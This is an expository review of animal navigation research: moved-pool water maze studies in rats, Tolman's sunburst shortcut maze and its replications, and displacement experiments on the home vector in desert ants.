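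Both groups learned equally well, taking about 30 seconds to find the platform at first and about 2.4 seconds by the end. On all four probes, every rat in the unmoved pool went first to the platform's location, and every rat in the moved pool went first to the relative location. If each rat were equally likely to reach either spot first, all eight would agree less than 1 percent of the time.

Most other measures gave the same result. On every probe, rats in the moved pool entered the area around the relative location sooner than the area around the absolute one, and spent more time there. They also swam across the exact relative location more often, but this difference was significant only on the first probe. The platform's old place in the room seemed to mean little to them, since no measure showed a difference between their response to it and the other group's response to an untrained spot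 on the far side of the unmoved pool.

The preference persisted through several other changes in training. In one experiment, the platform moved to a new location after every fourth trial, which might have encouraged rats to learn more about the room. Six of eight rats still went first to the relative location when the pool moved.

### Can rats learn the place in the room?

Hamilton and colleagues then tried to teach place directly, as Blodgett and Skinner had. They alternated the pool between two positions while keeping the platform at one point in the room. The rats learned to swim to the platform in both. When tested with the pool in a familiar position, seven of eight went straight to the right place. But when the pool was in a new position, only two of eight did. The other six went to one of the two locations, relative to the pool, where the platform had been during training. They seem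 to have learned a separate rule for each pool position, much like the heading rules that could solve a rotating maze.

With four training positions, the results looked more like place learning. When the pool moved to a new position, six of eight rats reached the platform's place in the room before a comparison spot a quarter-turn away around the pool's center. They also spent more time near the platform's place. They had learned more slowly than a second group, whose platform stayed in the same spot within the pool as the pool moved. This slower learning agrees with the T-maze results.

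However, the coordinates leave room for doubt about what the six rats had learned. During training, the pool's center was 37.5 cm north, east, south or west of the platform. For one of the probes it was at (26.5, 26.5), with the platform's place at (0, 0). The two nearest training positions were (0, 37.5) and (37.5, 0), where the platform lay due south and due west of the pool's center. A rat that searched in either of these same positions relative to the pool would swim to (26.5, −11) or (−11, 26.5). Both points are about 29 cm from the platform's place, and Hamilton and colleagues counted any rat that came within 33 cm as having reached it. They could therefore have counted a rat as a place learner when it was using the platform's direction from the pool's center. The rats also crossed the platform's exact location more often than the comparison spot, which is somewhat better evidence of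 place learning, but a path between the two points would also pass close to that location.

### Which frame of reference?

Hamilton and colleagues call swimming to the relative location "directional responding". The term is easy to misread, because no single compass direction leads to the platform from all four starts. If the platform is east of the center, a rat starting in the northwest has to swim roughly east, and one starting in the southeast has to swim almost due north. So the rats can't be using one fixed compass direction, as they could in a T-maze.

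In 2007 Hamilton's group proposed that the rat uses room cues, such as posters and doors, to choose a heading, then searches at the right distance from the pool wall. On this account, the rat needs a suitable heading for each starting point. The probes used new starting points, so it would have to work out a heading it had never swum in training.

In 2008 they added an alternative, in which the rat uses the pool as its frame of reference. A round pool looks the same all the way around, so the rat needs the room cues to work out which side the platform is on. It might learn, for example, that the platform is halfway out from the center on the side nearest the chalkboard. When the pool is moved, the rat goes to the same spot in the pool. It still has a place goal, but one defined relative to the pool rather than the room.

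In the T-maze, too, a rat heading west and a rat heading for the west end of the maze would enter the same arm, however far the maze was shifted. The rats that Blodgett and Skinner classed as direction learners may therefore have been going to a place within the maze.

One of the 2008 experiments favors the pool-frame account because the rats had never swum in the test room before the test, so they could hardly have learned which way to swim from each start. They learned the task in a different room. In the test room, the experimenters only put them on the platform for two minutes, either once or four times, and the rats could have seen where in the pool they were sitting. The experimenters then moved the pool and let them swim. Twelve of 16 went to the relative location first. That isn't a large majority, and the differences on the other measures were not significant for the group as a whole.

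The rats that learned a constant relative location in a pool with four positions also fit this account, since the heading they needed depended on where they started. An older lesion experiment by Pearce, Roberts and Good fits it too. Rats with hippocampal damage could still swim a learned distance and direction from a conspicuous landmark, but they could not solve the standard water task. If the standard task required only a heading and a distance, these rats might have been expected to solve it.

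*Place cells* are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In studies that Whyte reviews, most place cells kept firing at the same locations on the apparatus when experimenters shifted it by 33 to 120 cm. When experimenters rotated the visual cues in the room, the firing locations rotated with them. This is roughly what one would expect if rats used the apparatus to determine position and the room to determine direction, although few of these recordings came from rats that were solving a spatial problem at the time.

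### Taking away the wall

If the wall matters because it defines the frame of reference, making it less visible should encourage rats to use the room cues. If the room cues alone already set the heading, this change should leave the initial heading the same and affect only the search afterward. In the last of their six experiments in 2008, Hamilton and colleagues filled the pool nearly to the top, so that only 4 cm of the wall showed above the water instead of 22 cm. Clear plastic panels kept the rats from climbing out. On probes after 12 and 24 trials, six of eight rats in the moved pool went first to the platform's place in the room. They reached that area sooner than its place relative to the pool and spent more time there. The preference was modest. The differences in crossings and average distance were not significant, and a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur by chance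 more than a quarter of the time.

It also didn't last. Hamilton, Akers and colleagues, in *Evidence for a shift from place navigation to directional responding*, used the same full pool but gave each rat only one probe, after different amounts of training:

| Training trials before the probe | Preferred the place in the room | Preferred the relative location |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 rats | 1 rat |
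| 24 | 4 rats | 4 rats |
| 36 | 0 rats | 8 rats |

Hamilton and colleagues rechecked the earlier data and found that the preference for the room had not been significant after 24 trials there either. They suggest that this may be the first unambiguous case of rats switching from a true place strategy to something else, since experiments on dry land had not ruled out that the rats were following a direction. The rats may have switched because they gradually came to rely on what they could still see of the pool's edge. The switch would then be a change of reference frame, from the room to the pool, with the rats going to a place both before and after.

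The ordinary pool's higher wall hid more of the room, but this may not be why rats there ignored the platform's place. Most of the landmarks were high on the room's walls, and rats learned faster in the ordinary pool than in the full one.

Experiments with people weaken this explanation further. In *Control of rodent and human spatial navigation by room and apparatus cues*, Hamilton, Johnson and colleagues (2008) had students steer through a pool on a computer screen. The pool's wall could be tall, very low or, unlike a real pool's wall, completely invisible. The table covers only students who had learned to take direct paths and whose pool moved before the probe.

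| Wall | Went to the relative location | Went to the place in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Tall | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Very low | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Invisible | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The very low wall hid almost none of the room, but everyone still went to the relative location. Students went to the place in the room only when they couldn't see any boundary. The numbers are small, and the last row covers an unusual group, since only 8 of 24 students learned direct paths with the invisible wall, compared with 18 of 24 with the tall one. The poorer learning with the invisible wall is evidence that seeing a wall helps people find the platform, even though the wall looks the same from every side.

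In another experiment, Hamilton and colleagues tracked students' gaze and found that the students looked mainly at the room early in each trial and mainly at the pool later. This fits the idea that room cues set the heading and the pool wall sets the distance. But a person who remembered a location within the pool might look in the same order, checking the room to choose the correct side and then the wall to find the exact spot.

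### Does the standard pool test place learning?

Hamilton and colleagues concluded in 2008 that the typical Morris water task measures directional responding rather than true place navigation. They also argued that their results are hard to reconcile with a single mental map of pool and room. If a rat had such a map and the shift distorted it, the platform's old position within the pool would have to seem more like the platform's original place in the room than that place itself did.

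A map that gives more weight to nearby boundaries than to distant objects would send the rat to the relative location. There, the rat is exactly as far from every part of the pool wall as it was on the platform. At the platform's old place in the room, the nearest wall is now on the opposite side. A 75 cm move changes the view of the room only moderately. If a poster hangs 3 m straight ahead and the rat moves 75 cm sideways, the poster's bearing changes by about 14 degrees.

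*The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space*, a review, suggests that rats may locate the platform mainly by the pool's boundaries, while the room cues provide a sense of direction that lets them tell one part of the pool from another. On this view, the rats in the moved pool showed that they had learned a place.

The disagreement is partly about the word "place". Rats in the standard pool mostly don't navigate by place if the word means a point in the room, but the same swims could be evidence of place learning if it means a point in whatever frame of reference the animal is using. Shifting the pool can show which frame controls the search, but it can't by itself rule out that the rat has learned a heading for each starting point and a distance from the wall.

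Even so, going to a spot in the pool and going to a spot in the room appear to be different skills. The same review describes experiments by Akers and colleagues in which young rats could swim to a location relative to the pool at about 20 days of age but could not reliably reach a fixed place in the room until about 26 days.

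## The sunburst maze: a blocked path and a choice of new ones

In a 1946 shortcut experiment, Tolman and colleagues blocked the only path their rats had ever taken to the food and offered them several new ones, one of which pointed to where the food had been. The new paths spread out like the sun's rays, so psychologists call the apparatus the sunburst maze.

### Defining an expectation

The experiment grew out of the new definition of "expectation", which replaced one that a believer in stimulus-response habits could have accepted unchanged. Under the new definition, "this rat expects food at location L" means that the rat will run down the path pointing directly to L when five conditions hold:

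1. The rat is hungry.
2. It has had training on path P.
3. It is now on path P.
4. Something blocks path P.
5. Other paths lead away from P, and one of them points directly to L.

A rat that takes some other path under these conditions does not expect food at L. In symbols, the definition is C → (E ↔ S), where C stands for the five conditions, E for "the rat expects food at L" and S for "the rat takes the path pointing to L". The definition does not apply to a rat for which C is false, such as one that has just eaten.

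Tolman and colleagues used a human example to explain why they wanted this kind of definition. A person who reads and believes that there is bread in the kitchen may do nothing until she is hungry. Her actions then depend on where she is. If she knew the kitchen only as the end of familiar routes, she would be stuck if they were all blocked.

A definition can't be true or false, but it may turn out that nothing fits it. The experiment tested whether any rats fit this definition, so it didn't need to show that most rats take shortcuts.

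The definition is limited because it is based on only one sign of an expectation. By this definition, a rat that remembers exactly where the food was, but looks for a way back onto its old route, does not expect food there.

### Eighteen new paths

The 56 female rats came from two lines that the psychologist Tryon had bred, one to make few errors in a long maze and the other to make many. All had just finished 18 days of trials in that maze. In the new apparatus, a rat crossed a round table about 90 cm wide, entered a walled alley straight ahead, turned left, right and right again, and ran 1.5 m along a final path to the food. The only light in the room was a 5-watt lamp about 15 cm behind the food, shining down this path. Over four days, the experimenters started the rats farther and farther from the food. By the end, each rat had made five full runs.

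On the fifth day, the experimenters removed the food and everything beyond the alley, blocked the alley's far end, and put 18 new paths around the table at 10-degree intervals. Path 1 pointed straight to the right as seen from the start, and the numbers ran counterclockwise. Path 6 ended about 10 cm from where the entrance to the food box had been. Paths 9 and 10 lay on either side of the old alley. The room was too small for full-length paths on the left, so paths 13 to 18 were 60 cm long and the others were 1.8 m.

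Each rat had one trial, in which it ran into the alley, came back out and explored. Every rat went around the edge of the table at least once and tried more than one path, usually running out 30 to 45 cm and turning back, before settling on another. Choosing took about three and a half minutes on average, and three rats made no choice within the six-minute limit. The results table shows which paths the other 53 chose and what would be expected if the 12 long paths were equally likely.

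| Path | Rats | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (nearest the old food site) | 19 (36%) | 4.4 |
| 1 (far right) | 9 (17%) | 4.4 |
| 5 and 7 (either side of path 6) | 5 (9%) | 8.8 |
| 9 and 10 (either side of the alley) | 5 (9%) | 8.8 |
| The other six long paths | 15 (28%) | 26.5 |

If the rats had chosen independently and at random, 19 or more would have taken path 6 in far fewer than one in a million experiments. But their choices may not have been independent. The experimenters turned the tabletop between rats but left the paths in place, so a rat could have followed an earlier rat's scent. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, think scent alone is an unlikely explanation because later experimenters who also left the paths in place found no shortcutting.

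Tolman and colleagues concluded that some rats learn to expect food at a location. They thought the rest had not had enough training. They doubted that the rest had been overtrained on the old route, because so few rats chose the paths beside the alley. They also doubted that a difference in ability explained the split, since ten of the 19 came from the low-error line and nine from the high-error line.

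### The lamp behind the food

A rat could have reached path 6 without knowing where the food was in the room. The accounts from the cross-shaped maze make these predictions here:

| What guides the rat | Predicted path |
|---|---|
| Place where the food was | 6 |
| Lamp as a beacon | 5 or 6 |
| Stored vector from the table to the food | 6, with some errors onto 5 and 7 |
| Compass direction of the alley | 9 or 10 |
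| Response: run straight on across the table | 9 or 10 |
| Response: make the next turn in the sequence (left) | 18 |

The sunburst maze can show whether an animal heads for the food or repeats the start of its old route, but not whether an animal that heads for the food is navigating by place, beacon or vector.

Tolman and colleagues accepted that the rats needed the lamp, but thought they used it as a landmark to judge their own position rather than simply running toward it. During training, a rat on the last path faced the lamp head-on, while on path 6 the light reached it at an angle of 50 degrees. If these two views were similar enough to draw rats to path 6, the lamp should also have drawn them to paths 5 and 7, where the angles were 40 and 60 degrees, but only five rats took either path.

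This reply has two weaknesses. Duvelle and Grieves point out that the rats explored before choosing, so they could have compared views and picked the path where the view best matched what they saw in training. The lamp also had a reflector, so it may have looked brighter from some paths than from others, and nobody recorded this.

The same five rats are also a problem for the place account. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, takes up a point that Gentry, Brown and Kaplan made in 1947. Paths 5 and 7 also pointed almost at the food, and all the paths looked alike, so rats using a map should have clustered around path 6. Rats following a stored vector with some error should have clustered there too. Yet of the 34 rats that didn't take path 6, only five took path 5 or 7, and about six would have done so if the rats had spread evenly over the other 11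 paths. A peak this narrow is hard to explain with any of the three accounts.

Another possibility is that the rats used an unrecorded cue in the room. A year later, in the same laboratory, Ritchie found that rats in a cross-shaped maze were orienting toward their home cages. Duvelle and Grieves suggest that cages may have stood in the sunburst room too, though they call this speculative.

Moving the lamp before the test would have shown whether the rats were approaching it. Tolman's group didn't try this, but Gentry, Brown and Kaplan did. According to Kim, the rats in their experiment still favored the paths beside the alley, both when the lamp stood at the end of path 14 and when a much brighter bulb stood in the original position. In the experiments that Duvelle and Grieves reviewed, no group of rats clearly preferred a path leading to a light. These other experiments therefore give little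 support to the beacon explanation, although it remains possible for Tolman's 1946 rats.

### Which choices counted

The experimenters recorded a choice only when a rat reached the end of a path. A rat that ran 40 cm along path 9, turned back and later ran to the end of path 6 counted only for path 6. The 36 percent figure therefore describes where rats ended up after several minutes of exploring, which may differ from where they first headed. But several later teams used the same rule and found no shortcutting, so the rule alone doesn't produce the effect.

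Leaving out the short left-hand paths is a more obvious problem, because a rat that made the next turn in its learned sequence would take path 18. Eight rats ran down one of the short paths, and the experimenters counted each rat's next choice instead.

This could have added at most four rats to the 19 counted on path 6, because four of the eight went on to path 1. At least 15 of the 53 rats therefore took path 6 as their first choice, compared with about three expected if they had chosen randomly among the 18 paths.

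### Attempts to repeat the result

Gentry, Brown and Kaplan copied the apparatus and procedure in 1947, except that they made all 18 paths full length. Kim reports that 37.5 percent of their rats took path 9 or 10 and none took path 6. After nine more training runs over five days, still no rat took path 6. Birch and Korn kept the short left-hand paths in their 1958 replication. In one group of 12 rats, five made no choice within six minutes, and none of the other seven took path 5, 6 or 7. Another 20 training runs didn't produce shortcuts either. These results are evidence against the idea that the other rats in the 1946 experiment only needed more practice.

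In 1948, Gentry's group published a second experiment, which measured how well the rats had learned the route. The group trained 80 rats in a maze with eight choice points that began on one side of the table and ended at food on the other. After 11 daily runs, the rats were making about one error every three runs. In the test, 52.5 percent took one of the two paths nearest the blocked one, although these led away from the food and the lamp. Five percent took the direct path, half the share expected from random choice among ten paths.

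Duvelle and Grieves compared 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original. They compared the choices in each experiment with 1,000 simulated sets of random choices. They classified the experiment by the type of path that subjects chose most often, provided that its count exceeded the chance average by more than 1.96 standard deviations. Otherwise, they classified the experiment as showing no preference. The numbers of experiments below were calculated from the percentages.

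| Most popular path | Share | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the trained path | 32% | 15 |
| No preference | 26% | 12 |
| Shortcut to the goal | 17% | 8 |
| Some other path with no special feature | 13% | 6 |
| Toward or away from a cue such as a light | 6% | 3 |
| Outermost path | 6% | 3 |

The analysis counted ties as shortcuts, which favored Tolman's result. It left out animals with brain damage, untrained animals and, wherever possible, all choices after the first. Dawson's 1972 study is one of the 13, but he reported only averages, so the calculation doesn't include his data.

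The 17 percent isn't a replication rate in the usual sense, because many of the experiments deliberately changed something, such as the position of the lamp or the start, and an experiment on a handful of rats counts as much as one on 53. In a small group, "no preference" may only mean there were too few animals to detect one.

Random choice would put the shortcut over the threshold in just a few percent of experiments, so eight positive results are more than expected by chance. But most of them are weak evidence for maps. One came from a group of four blind rats. Another came from an experiment by Harley in which the shortcut was also one of the two paths beside the trained one, and her next group of rats didn't favor it. The rest, apart from the original experiment, came from people, who relied heavily on a light near the goal.

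Duvelle and Grieves looked for differences in procedure that would explain why the original result differs from later ones. No later team used Tryon's two lines of rats or gave its animals the same 18 days in his maze, which may have made the original rats unusually comfortable exploring. Ritchie came closest, with rats bred from a cross between the two lines, and found no significant shortcutting. But he moved the start to the opposite side of the table, so his experiment wasn't an exact repetition. Sex, age, scoring and amount of training don't explain the difference.

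The failed replications remain little known. By May 2025, other publications had cited the original paper 191 times, while six of the 12 later studies had fewer than ten citations each. *Rodent maze studies*, a 2024 review, describes the 1946 result and lists five later studies that used the maze, but does not give their results in that passage.

### Why rats stay near the old path

Taking a path beside the blocked one could be a sensible plan. The psychologist David Olton argued in 1979 that a rat trained on a roundabout route should try to rejoin it beyond the obstruction. If so, rats should prefer whichever of the two neighboring paths is more likely to cross the old route, but Duvelle and Grieves found no such preference across the experiments. They think the rats were more likely heading for the far side of the table, as they had learned to do. In the terms used here, that could be a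 direction strategy or a response strategy.

Part of the preference may come from the apparatus. Untrained rats also favored these paths until the experimenters removed the original path. Trained rats kept the preference even then, so training seems to strengthen it.

Turning habits may also affect which path rats choose. In *A reinvestigation of cognitive maps*, Young, Greenberg and Paton (1967) tested rats in a version of the maze without visual cues, and the rats still tended to choose paths on the right, the side where the food had been. The original route had two right turns and one left. When the team used equal numbers of right and left turns and made the last one a left, the tendency to go right disappeared.

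### People in a virtual sunburst maze

Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality, with high walls along every corridor. Sixty people wearing headsets each made seven training runs to a picture of a packet of potato chips. The experimenters then blocked the usual corridor, opened 18 new ones and recorded which one each person walked a third of the way down. Afterward, they returned people to the training maze's central chamber and asked them to point to the goal.

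| Lighting (20 people each) | Median path chosen | Average pointing error |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp near the goal throughout | between 6 and 7 | 33.4° |
| No lamp | 9 | 32.4° |
| Lamp near the goal, moved to the left for the test | 9 | 26.3° |

With the lamp in place, four of the 20 people took path 6, more than took path 5, which led more directly to the lamp. Without the lamp, only one person took path 6. The lamp helped, but people weren't just walking toward it, because few followed it when it moved.

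All three groups pointed about equally well, and much better than the 90-degree average error expected from random pointing. Duvelle and Grieves take this as a sign that the test doesn't measure what people know about the layout. But the average pointing error was about 30 degrees, the same as the angle between paths 6 and 9, so some people who took path 9 may have misjudged where the goal was.

The maps that people drew afterward leave the same possibility open. Most were fairly accurate, but they often made the last stretch about as long as the others. In such a layout, the left turn and the last stretch cancel out, and the goal lies straight ahead, where paths 9 and 10 lead. Wilson and Wilson noticed that the drawings were shifted toward the paths people chose. They doubted that maps had guided the choices, because ratings of map quality were almost unrelated to path choice and because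 the groups drew equally good maps but chose differently. The first argument is not very strong, since 62 percent of the drawings received the same rating.

Doner, Zheng and colleagues reported three more experiments in a virtual copy of the maze in *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices* (2023). People mostly followed the route they had learned or headed for the light. Adding distant landmarks barely changed the share who took the shortcut, which Duvelle and Grieves put at 13.2 percent without landmarks and 13.6 percent with them. Letting people walk on a treadmill, so they could feel their own movements, didn't change the overall pattern either.

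### From shortcuts to maps

To take the shortcut using a map, an animal has to remember where the food was, expect it to still be there, know its own location, work out the direction to the food and treat an unfamiliar path as a way of getting there. If it fails at any of these steps, it can end up taking the wrong path.

Rats in the sunburst maze don't seem to lose their sense of direction. Muir and Taube recorded *head-direction cells*, neurons that fire when an animal's head points in a particular direction, in four rats. The cells' preferred directions shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test, according to Duvelle and Grieves, yet the rats took the shortcut in only one of 16 tests.

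The change of apparatus could cause problems at other steps. One experimenter noted that rats urinated and defecated more during the test, a sign of anxiety. Robert Woodworth, an early critic, remarked that a rat on an open table can see that the old path and the food box are gone, so it has little reason to head for where the food was. Duvelle and Grieves add that the rats' long hesitation in 1946 doesn't seem to reflect a well-formed map. But rats might also hesitate out of fear or curiosity, with or without such a map.

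A failed shortcut is therefore evidence that the animal didn't use a map to choose its path in that test, but it is much weaker evidence about the animal's goal. A rat may be trying to reach a particular place by any route it knows, without being able to infer a route it has never traveled. Grieves and Dudchenko found a pattern of this kind in 2013, when rats failed to take a new shortcut but could take one they had used before. The 1946 definition doesn't distinguish a rat that can't work out the new route from one that doesn't know where the food was.

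Success is ambiguous as well, because path integration can also take an animal straight to a goal. The four blind rats in the study by Young and colleagues may have found the shortcut this way, since they couldn't see any landmarks.

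## Displaced desert ants and the stored home vector

Desert ants are much better subjects than blind rats for a test of path integration. Ants of the North African genus *Cataglyphis* forage alone, and one species, *Cataglyphis fortis*, lives on flat, bare salt pans with almost no landmarks. A forager walks tens or even hundreds of meters from the nest and then has to find its way back to a small hole in the ground. If an experimenter moves the ant just before it starts home, its running estimate of its position becomes wrong by a known amount.

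### The home vector as a running sum

The ant needs a compass and a measure of distance. It takes compass directions from the sky and measures distance by its own walking. If sᵢ is the direction and length of the ant's i-th step, its position relative to the nest after n steps is the sum of those steps, and the home vector is the same sum with the sign reversed:

H = −(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Steps toward home also update H, so it shrinks during the return trip and reaches zero when the ant arrives at the nest. Carrying the ant doesn't change H, because the ant takes no steps. If an experimenter carries the ant from the feeder F to a release point R, an ant that follows H should therefore end up at R + H. This point is the *fictive nest*, where the nest would be if R were the feeder. It differs from the real nest by R − F, the distance and direction that the experimenter carried the ant.

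Suppose an ant's nest is at (0, 0), where coordinates give meters east and north. The ant walks out in three straight stretches, (4, −3), (−7, −4) and (3, −3), and finds food at (0, −10). It has walked about 17 m but is 10 m from the nest, and its home vector is (0, 10), or 10 m north. The experimenter then carries it 100 m east and releases it at (100, −10).

| What the ant does | Path after release | Endpoint |
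|---|---|---|
| Heads for the real nest, knowing where it is | straight, about 100 m, almost due west | (0, 0) |
| Runs off its home vector | straight, 10 m north | (100, 0) |
| Repeats its outward movements | winding, about 17 m | (100, −20) |
| Retraces its outward movements in reverse | winding, about 17 m | (100, 0) |

An ant that retraced a winding outbound trip would end at the same point as one that followed its stored home vector, but only the second would run straight. *Accuracy and spread of nest search behaviour in the Saharan silver ant* (Pfeffer, Wahl and Wolf, 2020) notes that *Cataglyphis* ants are known for returning home in a straight line after meandering trips of several hundred meters. These straight returns can't be replays of the outbound trips.

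Ants that experimenters caught on their very first visit to a feeder ran most of the distance indicated by their home vector. They had no earlier trip home from there to repeat, which counts against the idea that displaced ants are only repeating a learned trip. Learning could explain the runs of ants that had used the same feeder for a few days, since they had walked home from it many times and might have learned to go 10 m north with food in their jaws.

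In another experiment, ants walked to food through an L-shaped channel, 6 m one way and then 2 m at a right angle. After at least four days of training, experimenters lengthened the first leg to 12 m for a single trip. They caught ants from both routes at the feeder and released them on open ground. Ants that had just walked the usual route ran 5.3 m on average before they began to search. Those that had just walked the longer route ran 10.9 m, and their direction changed to match the new route. Both groups stopped somewhat short of the true distances, 6.6 and 12.4 m. The run home therefore depended on the last trip out, even though the feeder and the final leg looked the same as on every other day.

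### Release on a distant test field

In the basic displacement test, the experimenter catches an ant at a feeder, carries it in a dark container to unfamiliar ground, and traces its path on a grid painted there. In the classic study, *Searching behaviour of desert ants, genus Cataglyphis (Formicidae, Hymenoptera)* (Wehner and Srinivasan, 1981), the ants ran the direction and distance of their stored home vector, then searched around the point where it ended.

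Merkle, Knaden and Wehner (2006), in *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, measured the errors. They put feeders 5, 10 or 20 m south of a *C. fortis* nest and released the ants on a test area about 100 m away, behind a sandy bank. Each ant carried a piece of biscuit or a dead fly, as it would on a normal trip home. The table gives the median distance from the fictive nest.

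| Feeder distance | Ants tested | End of the straight run | Center of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 51 | 1.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 10 m | 53 | 2.5 m | 3.0 m |
| 20 m | 50 | 2.5 m | 4.3 m |

The two measures differ because nobody can see exactly where an ant ends its run. Merkle and colleagues looked for a turn of at least 30 degrees that the ant did not reverse within the next 3 m, but by then the ant might already have been on its first search loop. They therefore also located the half-meter square where each ant's search was densest.

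During the search, the ant walks in loops that grow larger with time. Every so often it returns to where the search began and sets off in a new direction. In the 10 m and 20 m groups, the end of an ant's run was closer to the center of its own search than to the centers of other ants' searches, so each ant was apparently searching around its own mistaken estimate of the nest's position.

The farther the ants had foraged, the more widely they searched. Merkle and colleagues compared searches over the same walking distance, 40 m, and found that ants from the 5 m feeder covered a much smaller area than the others. This makes sense because errors in the home vector build up with distance. They describe the wider loops as a sign of lower confidence, but also say that the ants surely cannot measure the uncertainty. A rule that makes the loops larger after longer trips would produce the same result.

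These ants were about 100 m from home and searched within a few meters of the fictive nest. This rules out the first row of the coordinate table, in which the ant knows where it is. The ants could still have been trying to reach their real nest, because nothing on the test field could have revealed its direction, and even an animal whose only goal was the nest would have gone to the wrong place. To learn more, experimenters had to give the ants evidence that their vector was wrong, or change the vector itself.

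### Making the vector wrong

In 2006, researchers from the University of Zurich caught ants at a feeder 8 m south of the nest and released them less than 2 cm from the nest entrance. None of the 15 ants went inside to stay. They ran north, away from the nest, and began searching about 8 m from it. One stumbled into the entrance hole, but it hurried out and ran its full home vector like the rest.

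The researchers put another 20 ants into the nest itself by trapping them under a jar over the entrance until they went down. Seventeen came back out within six hours, and all headed south toward the feeder. The two groups had arrived with the same home vector but left in opposite directions. *The architecture of the desert ant's navigational toolkit* describes the mechanism this suggests. Once an ant enters the nest, its running sum goes back to zero, but it keeps a copy of the full vector from the food site. On its next trip, it uses that copy with the sign reversed.

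The ants could also have run south by following landmarks or scent along the familiar route. To test this, the researchers built a round arena, 1 m across, over a nest, with a wall that hid the surroundings. After the ants had found the feeder at the arena's edge, the researchers poured them back down the nest pipe and turned the arena by 180 degrees, so that any scent or mark on the floor now led the wrong way. The ants still went in the compass direction where the feeder had been, with an average error of 6 degrees.

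What resets the sum inside the nest is unclear. For five minutes, the team kept 20 more ants in small mesh cages in the dark nest entrance, where they could touch nestmates and the walls. When the cages opened, four ants walked into the nest and 16 ran the distance and direction stored in their home vectors, so smell, darkness and contact with nestmates were not enough to reset the sum in most of them.

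Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, made the home vector wrong by adding to it. They had ants follow a familiar landmark route from the feeder to the nest several times in a row, without letting them go out in between. If the route is straight and has length L, the first walk home brings the sum to zero. After the second, the sum places the ant L beyond the nest, and after the third, 2L beyond it, so the home vector points back toward the feeder and grows with each repeat.

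When these ants followed their vectors, they ran away from home. Andel and Wehner conclude that the ants were not using map-like knowledge of where the nest and feeder were. The result is also evidence against a simpler direction strategy, like the one that may explain many of the rats' choices in T-mazes, because an ant that had only learned "home is south of the food" would have gone the right way.

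The distance part of the sum can also be wrong. Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf, also in 2006, let ants walk 10 m along a straight channel to a feeder and then changed the length of their legs. They gave some ants stilts made of pig bristles and cut off the ends of other ants' legs. In a second channel, ants with normal legs began searching for the nest after about 10 m, ants on stilts after about 15 m, and ants on stumps before 6 m.

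An ant that measures distance in strides would make this error. If it takes n strides of length a on the way out, and its strides then change to length b, the same n strides on the way home cover a distance nb instead of na. The error should disappear when the ant uses the same legs in both directions, because a and b are then equal. As predicted, both groups searched at roughly the right distance after they had gone back into the nest and walked out to the feeder on their altered legs.

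### A trip that starts home from the wrong place

The ants in all these tests faced a new error that they had little chance to learn about. *Open-jaw training* lets ants experience the same error many times. Each time an ant walks from the nest to the feeder, the experimenter carries it to the same release point before it starts home. The name comes from air travel, where an open-jaw ticket takes a passenger home from a different city than the one she flew to.

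In *Calibration processes in desert ant navigation*, Wehner, Gallizzi and colleagues (2002) did this with individually marked ants, watching every trip each ant made from its first visit onward. The feeder was 5 m south of the nest, and the ants were released 7.5 m east of the feeder. An ant's home vector therefore led 5 m north, to a fictive nest 7.5 m east of the real one. The real nest was 9 m from the release point, about 56 degrees to the west of that course. Here the ants could search until they found the nest, after which they usually set out for the feeder again.

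On the first trip, the ants ran north and searched evenly around the fictive nest. If they could learn the way from the release point to the nest, they should have turned westward on later trips until their course pointed home. Their course turned only 9.6 degrees on average and stopped changing after the third or fourth trip. Over 5 m, this brought them less than a meter closer to the nest. Some ants made more than 50 trips without taking a straight path home. On the 18th trip, the ants still walked 37 m on average to cover 9 m.

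The ants' learning showed mainly in their search. From the second trip on, they searched more on the nest's side of the release point than on the other, and the total distance fell sharply. To check that the ants weren't just responding to something at the nest site, Wehner and colleagues caught 16 ants about to enter the nest after five open-jaw trips and one direct return, and released them on a distant field. These ants still searched more on the side that had faced the nest during open-jaw training. The bias disappeared after further trips with a direct return.

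The ants also never learned separate vectors for the outbound and homeward trips. When their homeward course shifted, their next outbound course shifted by the same angle, so the two courses stayed opposite. Both seem to come from one stored vector, but an open-jaw trip needs two because the way back is not the reverse of the way out.

The small shift may partly reflect how the ants got home. In an earlier experiment, the ants had to walk from the release point to the nest through a straight channel. When they were later free to choose their course, they headed between the reverse of their outward course and the direct course to the nest, a much larger shift than 9.6 degrees. Wehner and colleagues discussed several possible reasons for the difference, including the long searches in their own experiment, but did not test them against each other.

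### When landmarks compete with the vector

Ants learn what their nest looks like from outside, so it is surprising that those released at the entrance walked away. How much a landmark affects an ant's route seems to depend on how much of the home vector remains.

Bregy, Sommer and Wehner (2008), in *Nest-mark orientation versus vector navigation in desert ants*, placed a black cylinder 41 cm high right behind a *C. fortis* nest and trained ants to visit a feeder 15 m away. They then released the ants on a distant field with an identical cylinder in various places. When the cylinder stood 3 m to one side of the release point, the ants drifted slightly toward it over the first few meters but then resumed their course. None began searching there, and 37 of 40 never entered the 2 m by 2 m square around it.

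The cylinder had a much greater effect near the end of the run. Bregy and colleagues measured how far the ants turned toward it, counting a direct approach from the release point as 100 percent. The largest deviation was 27 percent when the cylinder stood to the side at 5 m along the course, 57 percent at 10 m, and 80 percent at 15 m, level with the fictive nest. Since the same object had such different effects, the ants must have been weighing it against their vector. The ants at the nest entrance in 2006 still had their full vectors, so their behavior fits this pattern.

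Even a landmark that attracts an ant may not correct the ant's home vector. Knaden and Wehner (2005), in *Nest mark orientation in desert ants Cataglyphis*, trained ants whose nest was in the middle of a square of four black cylinders. On a test field without landmarks, the ants ran to the fictive nest and searched there for about two minutes. The experimenters quickly set up an identical square 3 m to the west. The ants went straight to it and searched a small area in the middle, as though the nest were there, until the experimenters removed the cylinders after one minute.

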